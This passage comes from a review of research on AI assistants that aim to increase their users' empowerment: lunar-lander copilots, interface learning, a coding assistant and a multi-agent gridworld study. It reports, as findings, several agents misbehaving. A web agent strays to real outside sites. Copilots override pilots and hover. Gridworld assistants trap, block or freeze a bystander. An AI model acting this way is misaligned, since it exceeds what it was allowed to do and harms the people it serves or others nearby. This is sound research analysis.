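Here α is the copilot's tolerance, between 0 and 1. Suppose the best command is worth 10, the worst 0 and the pilot's 5. With a tolerance of 0.6, any command worth at least 4 is acceptable, so the pilot's command goes through. With a tolerance of 0.2, the minimum is 8, so the copilot substitutes the acceptable command closest to the pilot's. It might keep the pilot's left steering but switch the main engine on.

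Twelve people played 30 episodes alone and 30 with this copilot, at a tolerance of 0.6. Reddy and colleagues had first strengthened the craft's legs because the standard game was too hard. With the copilot, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often, but they found it inconsistent and too aggressive in stabilising the craft, which slowed the descent.

### Adding the bonus for simulated pilots

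Du and colleagues added AvE's variance proxy (section 3) to the copilot's reward as a bonus and gave the copilot a memory of the pilot's last 20 commands. Their baseline was a copilot without the bonus. Both copilots earned a reward for landing at the right site, so the experiment tests empowerment as an addition to a task reward, not in an assistant that has no information about success.

They began with four simulated pilots, each a flawed version of a program that lands 58.2% of the time by itself. The table gives the percentage of successful landings in 100 episodes, averaged over ten random seeds.

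| Pilot | Flaw | Alone | Copilot, no bonus | Copilot, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | Gives no commands | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Laggy | Repeats its last command 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Noisy | Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Sensor | Steers towards the site but never uses the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped the Noisy pilot most, perhaps because a slow, upright craft can survive a wrong command. But the baseline was weak here, because the Noisy pilot did worse with it than alone. In the 2018 simulations, a copilot without the bonus raised the success rate of a pilot with the same flaw from 15% to 24%.

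Each pilot's figure also comes from the copilot that suited it best. Du and colleagues tried bonus weights from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best, while the baseline had no bonus weight to tune. Selecting the best copilots could account for some of the smaller gains, such as the Noop pilot's 3.8 points, but probably not for a gain of 22 points.

### Twenty people, two copilots

In the user study, each participant practised for 25 episodes and then played 50 with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. Du and colleagues first trained both copilots for 500 episodes with the Laggy pilot, so that people would not have to crash hundreds of times to train them. They then adjusted the copilots as each person played. They also varied which copilot came first, so that general improvement at the game would not favour either one.

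People landed successfully 17% of the time with the baseline and 33% with the bonus (p < 0.0001), even though the bonus had made almost no difference to the Laggy pilot, with which both copilots had trained. This may be because real players make more mistakes like the Noisy pilot's.

However, nobody in this study played the measured episodes without a copilot, so we can't tell from it how much either copilot helped. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) tested eight people with and without a copilot. They reached the target 14% of the time alone, 68.2% with a standard copilot and 91.7% with the paper's own method, Interventional Diffusion Assistance. These rates can't be compared directly with Du and colleagues' 33% because the games may have had different settings, but they suggest that comparing the empowerment copilot with a stronger copilot that lacks the empowerment bonus would be a harder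 test.

Participants also answered seven questions about each copilot on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Running seven tests makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance, so Du and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The table shows four of the questions.

| Statement | No bonus | Bonus | p | Corrected p |
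|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 5.55 | 6.4 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| The copilot increased my performance | 5.6 | 6.4 | 0.032 | 0.21 |
| I had sufficient control over the lander's movement | 3.6 | 4.7 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 5.35 | 4.5 | 0.053 | 0.371 |

Only the first difference remains statistically significant after the correction. The answers about control favour the bonus, but they don't establish that people felt more in control. With 20 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect. When asked directly, people preferred the copilot with the bonus, with an average answer of 4.9 out of 7. The most common answer was 7, but the standard deviation was 2, so the average is only about two standard errors above neutral.

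### Why the craft steadies, and why it may never land

The bonus led the copilot to stabilise the craft, although nobody had programmed it to. Earlier systems for shared control used hand-made rules, such as virtual fixtures, which guide or restrict a machine's movements. The rollouts suggest how the bonus had this effect. If the craft is falling fast near the ground, ten random sequences of commands will all end in a crash at nearly the same spot, so the variance is low. If it is upright and slow with room below, the same sequences carry it to many different places, so the variance is higher. The copilot therefore gets a larger bonus by slowing the craft and keeping it level, which also gives the pilot time to aim.

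Participants reported that the copilot with the bonus gave them more stability but less use of the left and right thrusters. Most could work with this by letting the copilot manage the speed while they steered. The copilot without the bonus sometimes took over and flew away from the site. In one recorded episode, it swung the craft left while the player was trying to go right.

When the bonus has too much weight, the copilot overrides the pilot and hovers. Suppose hovering gives a variance of 10 at every step, landing is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.99. Hovering indefinitely is then worth 1,000 times the bonus weight. With a weight of 0.001 that is 1, far less than landing, but with a weight of 1 it is 1,000. A penalty of 100 for running out of time would hardly matter, because discounting reduces it to about 0.004 when it is 1,000 steps away. Since the bonus is part of the value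 of each command, the larger weight puts a command to descend below the copilot's minimum, and the copilot replaces it.

The right weight depends on the size of the landing reward and on the units of position, so a designer would have to find it again for every machine. Du and colleagues could find it by counting landings, but a device with many uses may have nothing comparable to count.

### Scoring an interface from its user's commands

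A person may also control a machine through signals that have no obvious meaning to it, such as eye movements or the positions of their fingers. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, train the interface that translates these signals into actions. Their method, called MIMI (mutual information-maximizing interface), doesn't need to know the task. It scores an interface by

I(X ; (S, S′)) = I(S ; X) + I(X ; S′ | S)

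Here X is the raw command, S the current state and S′ the next one. The first part measures how strongly the user's commands depend on the current state, and the second is effective empowerment over one step, with commands in place of actions. Reddy and colleagues add the first part because influence alone doesn't make an interface intuitive. Someone using a keyboard with scrambled letters can still type everything, but will press keys more randomly while searching for the right one, which lowers the first part.

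The trouble is that the same randomness raises the second part by an equal amount. Written out as entropies, the sum is

[H(X) − H(X | S)] + [H(X | S) − H(X | S, S′)] = H(X) − H(X | S, S′)

and the user's randomness in a given situation, H(X | S), cancels. If every key always has its own distinct effect, the last term is zero and the score is simply the variety of the user's key presses. Suppose someone uses four keys to move a cursor, and wants to go up half the time and in each other direction a sixth of the time. With a familiar layout they score 1.79 bits. With a scrambled one they might press keys at random and score 2 bits, so the objective would favour the scrambled layout.

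The score penalises interfaces that respond inconsistently or ignore differences between commands. Reddy and colleagues tested in three ways whether that is enough to find a good interface.

They first applied the score to recordings from four earlier studies, about 540,000 time steps in all, estimating it with a contrastive network much like ESR's. In those studies, people had typed by looking at buttons, moved a simulated robot arm with their eyes, and played Lunar Lander with a keyboard. The rank correlation between the score and the users' success averaged 0.43. In each of the five domains, the interface with the highest score was also the most successful, though the choice was essentially between a fixed interface and one that adapted to its user.

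Twelve people then used a mouse to move a cursor to a target while the interface rotated their movements by a hidden angle. MIMI tried each angle for ten episodes, computed its score, and used the scores so far to choose the next angle. After at most 300 episodes, which took less than half an hour, people reached the target faster than with random angles. Across users and interfaces, the rank correlation between score and success was 0.87.

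MIMI usually settled on no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees. People said that 180 degrees was also easy, because they could do the opposite of what they would normally do, but that 90 degrees was hard. The cancellation alone doesn't explain MIMI's preference, because every rotation keeps commands distinct. The preference may arise because people using a difficult rotation often got stuck at the edge of the screen, where different commands have the same effect. The estimator, which stops after 1,000 training steps, may also detect simple relationships more easily than complicated ones.

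Some of the improvement with MIMI could come from practice, because participants spent up to 300 episodes with it and 50 with random angles. Varying the order of the two phases reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

In the last test, Reddy himself played Lunar Lander by changing the distances between his thumb and the other four fingertips. After 200 episodes, he could usually avoid crashing and occasionally land. The interface never learned to fire the left thruster without the main engine, but he could still descend by alternating that combination with the right thruster. This was a demonstration with one expert user. The interface also had only eight adjustable numbers, far fewer than a flexible prosthetic arm would probably need.

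### Influence now or by the end of the flight

Much of the difficulty of measuring control lies in choosing how far ahead to measure a person's influence. In the recordings of the 2018 copilot, Reddy and colleagues at first found a strong negative correlation between the score and success. The copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, so the commands had little influence on the next state. When they instead measured influence on the state at the end of the episode, the correlation became positive, because a player who doesn't crash can still affect where the craft ends up.

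A timescale that suits one machine may be useless for another. ESR looks about ten steps ahead on average, which is a fifth of a second in Lunar Lander. Reddy and colleagues call the choice of timescale the main limit on their method's generality. They chose the longer timescale after comparing scores with the true rewards. A designer who doesn't know the user's task can't make that comparison.

The longer measure can also be high when a command predicts the outcome without affecting it (section 6). Suppose a player is equally likely to want the left or the right side, and steers toward it. The copilot ignores the first command because the craft is about to tip over, but the player's later commands bring the craft to the intended side 90% of the time. The first command had no effect, yet it shares 0.53 bits of information with the final position, because both depend on where the player wanted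 to go. AvE's rollouts avoid this error by choosing commands at random.

### Measured control and felt control

Psychologists use the term *sense of agency* for the experience of causing things to happen through one's own actions. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied it with 24 people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards objects. The arm moved in a blend of two directions:

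movement = r × robot's direction + (1 − r) × user's direction

The robot's share of control, r, was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The robot knew which object was the target and always headed straight for it. After trials in which they didn't know the robot's share, participants rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Their ratings of all four fell as the robot's share rose.

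Agency ratings and path length had a correlation of 0.52, so people tended to feel more agency when the arm took a longer route. Collier and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. The trade-off is partly built in, because the robot heads straight for the target, so giving it more control shortens the path and leaves the user with less control. But the trade-off was not strict, since some trials in which the robot had a large share of control combined a nearly direct path with an agency rating above neutral.

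They suggest that a robot could monitor the user's sense of agency through the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement. This fits the comparator model, in which people feel agency when the result of an action matches what they expected. If the user pushes forward and the robot steers left at the same speed, the angle is 18 degrees when the robot's share of control is 0.25 and 72 degrees when it is 0.75. If both steer forward, the angle is zero at any share. So two people could receive the same amount of automation and feel very different degrees of control.

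Felt control and empowerment should both fall as the robot takes over, so this study doesn't show that the two can differ. At a robot share of 1, the joystick still determined whether and how fast the arm moved, but its direction had no effect. Felt control and empowerment seem more likely to differ in a case like the lander's, where a copilot that overrides a command creates an immediate mismatch between the command and the result but keeps more options open for later. If people judge control mainly by whether the machine follows their commands from moment to moment, they could feel less in control while their empowerment, measured over a long horizon, is higher.

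The existing data can't settle this. In the cursor study, agreement with "I felt in control" averaged 4.08 out of 7 with random interfaces and 4.92 with MIMI, and this difference wasn't significant either. People did notice that the system improved over time (3.33 with random interfaces, 5.83 with MIMI). Better performance doesn't always reduce people's sense of control. Players landed more often with IDA than with the standard copilot, and they also rated it higher for control and autonomy. *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* (Setionago, 2026) reports on another study that favours a level of assistance between full automation and manual control.

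Collier and colleagues also let participants set the robot's share of control with a dial. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in about 54% of trials, but this is weak evidence of what people prefer, because the dial started at 0.5 and participants didn't touch it during the task in two thirds of trials. The participants came from a university research pool and were mostly under 30, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results to disabled people, who may experience agency differently. They cite an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were on average more satisfied with manual control, although full autonomy took significantly less effort.

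### Physical robots

No known user study from 2025 or 2026 trains a physical robot or an assistive device to increase its user's empowerment. Recent trials of shared control have tested assistants with other objectives. In *SAPS* (2026), 14 people shared control of a robot arm, simulated and real, with a policy already trained to move it. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) had 12 people steer a cursor under five conditions, including manual control, the 2018 copilot, IDA and a level of help that users set themselves. A similar study could add an assistant with an empowerment bonus as a sixth condition and compare it with manual control, a comparison missing from AvE's user study.

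Researchers would also need to ask comparable questions about control. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, recommends standard definitions and questionnaires, and studies that last longer than short laboratory tasks. Fifty episodes of Lunar Lander take less than 17 minutes, while someone might use a robotic arm for years and adapt their habits to it.

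The 2018 copilot has flown a real drone, without an empowerment bonus. Four people had to land the drone on a pad with its camera facing a particular object. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the person had in mind. Together, the person and the copilot succeeded more often than either did alone. Reddy and colleagues first trained the copilot in a simulator that treated the drone as a point with perfect sensors and no outside forces. If AvE ran its rollouts in that simulator, it would score a gusty spot the same as a calm one, even though the pilot would have less control in the gusty spot.

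## Can a language model assistant be trained this way?

When someone writes code with an assistant, the computer records every keystroke, so the assistant doesn't have to infer the person's actions from a camera, as a household robot would. Language models also predict what people will write next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), uses these predictions in a method called Empower to train a programming assistant.

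The assistant works like autocomplete. The state is the program text so far. At each turn the assistant suggests a continuation, and the person accepts or rejects it, then either writes more or declares the program finished. Ellis and colleagues start from the common complaint that such assistants suggest a large block of code that begins well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the person has to find and fix. They want the assistant to write the routine parts and stop when the person has a decision to make.

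### Choosing where to stop

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. Empower starts with a finished program and picks a random point in it. A language model then scores the text that really followed, and the method keeps the longest stretch for which

−log₂ π̂(stretch | text so far) < η

Here π̂ is the scoring model and η is a threshold in bits. The left-hand side is the total surprise of the stretch. The assistant learns to produce that stretch and then stop. The table gives an example with four tokens.

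| Token | Probability | Running product | Total surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Fourth | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1.58 |

With a threshold of 1 bit, the running product must stay above 0.5, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the person. This training needs no simulator or user ratings. Ellis and colleagues assume that the person would have accepted the text as a suggestion, since the person wrote it.

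The rule limits total surprise, which isn't quite the same as finding where the person has a decision to make. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the person has no real decision to make, but a threshold of 0.32 bits still ends the suggestion after 22 tokens. Ellis and colleagues used that threshold in their simulations. In their study with real people they used 4 bits, which would allow the fourth token in the table. It would also allow three consecutive choices between two equally likely tokens, which add up to 3 bits, so the assistant would learn to pick one of eight equally likely continuations for the person.

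### From likelihood to empowerment

The argument for the method uses effective empowerment. Let X be the person's next token and L⁺ the later text. Then

I(X ; L⁺ | text so far) = H(X | text so far) − H(X | L⁺, text so far) ≤ H(X | text so far)

If the next token is predictable, its entropy is low, and the person can't have much empowerment in writing it. Ellis and colleagues assume that a language model's probabilities are close to the person's, and estimate the entropy as the surprise of the token the person actually wrote. Adding up the surprise over several tokens estimates the entropy of the whole stretch.

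They call this a rough approximation, and an estimate from a single token can be misleading. Suppose a person writes one token 90% of the time and another 10%, and the model has these probabilities exactly right. The entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits when the person writes the common token and 3.3 bits when they write the rare one. A single estimate can therefore be below the true entropy, even though the average surprise can't be (section 7).

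The choice of horizon matters more. Ellis and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the later text is the text immediately after the person's token. That text contains the token, so H(X | L⁺, text so far) is zero and the bound is exact. Effective empowerment then equals immediate choice (the entropy of the next action, section 4). If a programmer is equally likely to call a counter "i" or "j", the choice scores 1 bit, the same as an even choice between a fast algorithm and a slow one.

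Looking further ahead wouldn't separate the two choices, because the counter's name stays in the file. Describing the later state by what the program does when it runs would help, since the name doesn't affect that. A goal-based measure like the one in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* would be another option, but it requires a model of how the world works, and training such a model is outside the paper's scope.

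The bound also applies only to the text that the assistant takes over. A low value means the person gives up little by not writing that text, but it doesn't show that they will have more influence afterwards. Ellis and colleagues argue that the person gets to the important decisions sooner, which is plausible, but the training doesn't measure this. AvE and ESR reward an assistant for higher estimates of the person's empowerment, whereas Empower trains it to imitate selected pieces of text.

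### Freedom or ignorance

The scoring model is the assistant before training. It receives the program text but not the problem the program is meant to solve, which causes some of its uncertainty.

One of the problems in the user study asks for a program that moves a player around a grid and prints "Game Over" if the player steps into lava. The programmer has read the instructions and has no choice about those words. A model given only the unfinished program might assign them a probability of 10%, because "You lose" would fit just as well. The surprise would then be 3.3 bits. If the model were also given the instructions, the surprise would be close to zero, even though the programmer's freedom would be the same.

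An assistant without the instructions is still right to stop, because it shouldn't guess what the program must print. Ellis and colleagues say the assistant stops because it has learned to continue only while it is confident about what the user will type. This behaviour is useful, but it depends on the model's confidence, and a designer could justify it without any theory of empowerment.

The difference would become important with a better scoring model. As the model gets better at predicting a particular programmer, the surprise of everything they write falls, and the assistant learns to write more for them. If the model could predict someone perfectly, the assistant would learn to write everything for them, including the parts they care about most. This is the problem described in section 2, where a fully predictable person has no effective empowerment to protect.

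An overconfident model could cause the same problem sooner. If the model assigns a 97% probability to sorting a list before searching it, the surprise is only 0.04 bits, and the assistant will suggest the sort even to a programmer with a good reason to leave the list alone. The programmer can reject the suggestion, unlike the pilot in section 9.

### Tests with a simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on solutions to 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. The method is meant for human-written text, but a language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote all the solutions, and nobody filtered out the wrong ones. The same model played the human in the tests, which used 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of competition problems. In each of up to 50 rounds, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected the assistant's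 suggestion and added up to 10 tokens. It was told to accept any suggestion, however short, that helped and introduced no bugs.

There were four main baselines. Base is the untrained assistant, and Base-10 is the same assistant with its suggestions cut off at 10 tokens. SFT-10 and SFT-20 are trained by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the programmer's next 10 or 20 tokens, whatever they are. The table gives Pass@1, the percentage of problems for which the finished program passed every test. The standard errors are between 1 and 2 percentage points.

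| Assistant | Empower | SFT-20 | SFT-10 | Base-10 | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 6.2 | 8.6 |

Empower did clearly better than every baseline with all three assistants. The 2025 abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a supervised fine-tuning baseline, but the average gain in these figures is 117% over SFT-20 and 109% over SFT-10. The closest single result is 191%, for the Llama assistant with a different simulated programmer. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* omits the claim.

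The other simulated programmer was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and Empower's lead was smaller with it. Empower's pass rate was 66% higher than the best baseline's for the Llama assistant, 43% higher for Qwen3-14B and only 10% higher for Qwen3-8B. That 10% is a difference of 2 percentage points, about one standard error.

With this programmer, the fine-tuned assistants also did worse than the untrained ones. For the Llama assistant, SFT-20 passed 9.7% of problems and Base passed 17.0%, which means that much of Empower's gain over fine-tuning was due to fine-tuning making the assistant worse. This may have happened because SFT-20 trains the assistant to reproduce tokens that depend on a problem it never receives, so it learns to guess. Empower's threshold removes many of those tokens from the training data.

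Ellis and colleagues don't report how the simulated programmers did without an assistant. This is a serious gap, because both programmers are larger models than the assistants, and Empower may have scored highest by interfering least. They acknowledge that an assistant can seem better when the programmer rejects its suggestions and solves the problem alone.

To allow for this, it adds a *discounted pass rate*, which gives a wrong program 0 and a correct one

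0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A programmer who reads and accepts 200 suggested tokens, then writes another 100, scores 0.93 for a correct program. Empower also did best on this measure. But writing all 300 tokens unaided would score 0.86, so programmers would average a higher score alone if their success rate were more than about 1.08 times their rate with the assistant. Without results for unassisted programmers, we can't tell whether they would have done better alone.

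### Could a length limit do the same?

The simulated results suggest that a limit on length doesn't explain the gain, even though short suggestions leave less room for mistakes. With Gemma as the programmer, cutting off the untrained assistant's suggestions at 10 tokens never raised the pass rate, and lowered it from 8.6% to 6.2% for Qwen3-14B. Training on stretches of 10 tokens instead of 20 helped the two Qwen assistants slightly and didn't help the Llama assistant. With Llama as the programmer, Ellis and colleagues also trained on random lengths of up to 30 tokens, which worked about as well as the fixed lengths.

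Short suggestions had a high acceptance rate but were not especially useful. The Llama programmer accepted 54% of the Llama assistant's suggestions under Base-10 and 32% under Empower, yet it solved far more problems with Empower.

However, none of these baselines has the same mixture of lengths as Empower. A better control would take the lengths that Empower chose and shuffle them among the training examples. If an assistant trained on the shuffled lengths did just as well, where each suggestion stopped wouldn't matter. Another control would leave the assistant untrained and cut off each suggestion when its running probability fell below the threshold, to test whether the training adds anything.

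### Eighteen real programmers

In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, the lava game or a program that simulates a keyboard with unusual special keys. They spent 25 minutes on it without an assistant, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was the Llama assistant trained with Empower, and the other was Base-20, the untrained version limited to 20 tokens. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

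Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, which checks only for a preference for Empower. A two-sided test gives 0.031, which is still fairly good evidence of a preference. Eleven people found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Seventeen said they had to delete its work less often. The table gives the recorded behaviour.

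| Measure | Empower | Base-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, its acceptance rate was 31% higher, and people deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion. The p-value for the acceptance rate is 0.0002, which is roughly what we get by treating all the suggestions as independent. But only 18 people received the suggestions, and someone who accepts one may be more likely to accept others, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value implies.

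Length could explain much more here than in the simulations, because Empower's suggestions were about half as long as Base-20's. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% from Base-20. They also accepted fewer suggestions from Empower, about 17 each compared with 21. Ellis and colleagues chose Base-20 because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it, which suggests that a stricter limit wouldn't have been more popular. However, they give no figures for the pilot.

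The paper doesn't report how many people solved their problem with either assistant. A difference in success would have been hard to interpret anyway, because participants had already worked on the same problem for up to 25 minutes before they used an assistant. The questionnaire covered relevance, deletions and enjoyment, but not control. So the study is reasonable evidence that people liked the Empower assistant more than this baseline, but much weaker evidence that it empowered them.

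People can like conversations that leave them worse off. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, a chatbot service, for signs that a conversation might distort someone's view of reality or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were more common in personal matters such as relationships. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues use "disempowerment" more broadly than the mathematical definition of empowerment would allow, and giving relationship advice is very different from completing code. The result is still a good reason not to treat user preference as a measure of empowerment.

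Ellis and colleagues note that all their experiments used competition problems and that ordinary code may need a better scoring model. No known study from 2026 has repeated their user study or tested the method on ordinary code.

### Estimating influence from recorded text

A text assistant could also use a longer horizon and a learned estimate of influence. The estimator that Song and colleagues tested in small games (section 5) works on text because a pretrained encoder first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers. However, it measures the empowerment of a language-model agent, not that of the agent's user. Song and colleagues also tested whether agents with higher effective empowerment do better at realistic tasks.

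Song and colleagues used WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with agents built on four language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On three of the four sites, they report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between estimated empowerment and reward. Ranking four models without ties can't produce these values, because the two highest possible correlations are 1 and 0.8, so the calculation may count repeated training runs separately. They found no clear relationship on the fourth site, a shop, and suggest that the agents could move around it easily but had trouble reasoning about prices.

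Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. This is still higher than the correlations for simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour is, which ranged from −0.04 to 0.16.

Some of the errors came from influence that was real but useless. On a copy of Reddit, the Qwen agent left the simulation for outside websites, including the real Reddit, in 40% of its attempts. It reached many different pages, which raised its estimated empowerment, but it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test for a shop, the smaller models invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages. The estimator counted this as influence, so the weakest models scored highest. In a similar test for an airline, where the models succeeded more often, the scores rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74.

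An assistant that used this estimator on a programmer could make the same mistake. A programmer who keeps making different typing errors, and gets a different error message each time, would appear to have a lot of influence. The assistant would then have a reason to leave the errors alone, or even to suggest code that produced more.

The estimator did better at detecting moments when an agent gained access to something. In one experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The true value can't be negative, and Song and colleagues attribute the negative scores to the approximation. Logging in carried no reward, so the estimator gave an important action a higher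 score without anyone labelling it.

A programming assistant would also need to recognise which of a person's choices will affect what they can do later. Empower's threshold can't identify those choices, because it treats a surprising variable name and a surprising algorithm alike. No known study has trained an assistant on a text-based estimate of its user's longer-term influence.

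## Who loses when an assistant empowers one person?

A care robot works around relatives and other carers as well as its user. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives this as a reason to look beyond the case of one assistant and one user. If the robot clears a corridor by stacking boxes against someone else's door, its user gains a choice and the other person loses one. A score based only on the user's empowerment leaves out the other person's loss.

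In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, Yang and colleagues call the other person the bystander. They measure the harm by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same environment:

D_B = J_B(reference) − J_B(trained)

The assistant's reward includes only the user's empowerment. J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps counting for less. A positive D_B means the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

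### Trading one person's influence for another's

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, such as shutting a door in a passage that both people use. They compare each person's total future empowerment after an action with the total under the reference assistant. Relative to that reference, a *local tradeoff action* raises the user's total by at least δ_U > 0 and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B > 0.

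Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant would in the same states, and let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else. The theorem's condition for disempowerment is

η × δ_B > ε

If η is 4 and each action reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits, the losses total at least 2 bits, which is more than the gains of up to 1 bit. The condition already assumes most of the conclusion, because it requires the losses to exceed the gains.

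The proof also counts some losses more than once. Suppose an assistant opens a gate, which gives the bystander 5 bits in total, then takes ten steps to reach and shut a door, which takes away 1 bit in total. The reference assistant stands still, and the trained assistant would abandon its plan if it ever stood still. Ignoring discounting, each of the ten steps counts as a tradeoff action with a loss of 1 bit, because each leads to the shut door. These add up to 10 bits, more than the 5-bit gain, so the theorem implies disempowerment even though the bystander ends up 4 bits better off.

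One could avoid this in the proof by evaluating each action as if the assistant followed the reference policy afterwards. Only shutting the door would then count as a loss. This works if a state's empowerment doesn't depend on the assistant's policy, which is true of the estimate in the experiments.

### Four hundred small grids

The experiments use 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids with walls and boxes, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. The user and the bystander are programs that take the shortest path to a goal, and whenever one arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. Neither learns to avoid the assistant. The generator puts some boxes next to the user and, where possible, keeps the other boxes off the bystander's route, so the layouts favour cases in which the user needs help and the bystander has something to lose.

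Yang and colleagues trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach their goal. The table gives the percentage of grids in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
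| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are 4 to 5 percentage points, except for the 96% figure, where the standard error is 2 points. The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. Being able to move any box reduced the empowerment assistant's rate from 56% to 31%, so more capability didn't always mean more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

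The definition counts any fall in empowerment, however small. If the published rates do the same, an assistant with no real effect would score about 50%, because random variation would put the bystander below the reference in half the grids. Rates of 43% or 56% would then be weak evidence of harm, but 96% would still be strong evidence. The average size of the loss would be more informative than the number of grids where a loss occurs.

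### How the estimate affected the freezing

To estimate a person's empowerment, the program simulates what follows each of their possible moves. Everyone else moves at random on that first step, and everyone, including the person, moves at random on the next two. The program then calculates the mutual information between the person's first move and their final position, treating all first moves as equally likely.

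This estimate differs from the definition, which covers all three of the person's actions and uses the policies everyone actually follows. In open space with four possible moves, the estimate is 0.62 bits, whereas the mutual information for three random moves together is 3.62 bits. Applying the definition exactly would give a value close to 0, because a program that always takes the shortest path to a known goal is almost completely predictable.

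The random simulation may explain the last row of the table. A bystander who crosses the user's path can delay the user, which reduces the goal-inference assistant's reward, and freezing the bystander prevents the delay. The empowerment score comes from simulations in which the bystander wanders at random, regardless of where they are actually heading. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant therefore allows for the bystander's movements in advance and has less reason to stop them.

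If this explanation is right, an assumption that made the estimate easier to compute also protected the bystander. Modeling the bystander more accurately, as someone who heads for a goal, might restore the assistant's incentive to freeze them. Researchers could test this by changing only the simulated bystander and retraining the assistant, but the paper reports no such test.

The goal-inference assistant also had an advantage because, according to an appendix, it observes the user's goal directly, although the main text describes it as inferring the goal. Its 96% rate may therefore reflect how an assistant behaves when it already knows what its user wants.

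### Ways of blocking someone

Yang and colleagues also examined the layouts with the most disempowerment and found a different kind of obstruction at each level of capability:

- An assistant that could only push moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened with the empowerment objective but not with goal inference.
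- An assistant that could also pull arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. This didn't happen in every training run.
- An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goals never appeared there. The effect was worse with goal inference, since the empowerment assistant gained something by opening up that part of the grid to the user.
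- An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when they tried to move near the user.

The estimate may have encouraged the assistant to stand in the gap. The simulations move the assistant at random too, so they treat it as an obstacle that will soon move away, even if its policy is to stay there.

The trapped bystander counts as disempowered only because the reference policy chooses the assistant's actions at random. A random assistant sometimes moves the box and frees the bystander, so an assistant that leaves the box alone makes the bystander worse off by comparison. If the reference were an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box in place would count as no loss. Neither reference is obviously right. A relative might reasonably complain that a robot blocked their door, but it is less clear that they could complain that it didn't clear a door that was already blocked.

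A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander too, which makes the reference easier to beat. This could contribute to the empowerment assistant's low rate of 27%, though that rate isn't significantly different from the 31% without freezing.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

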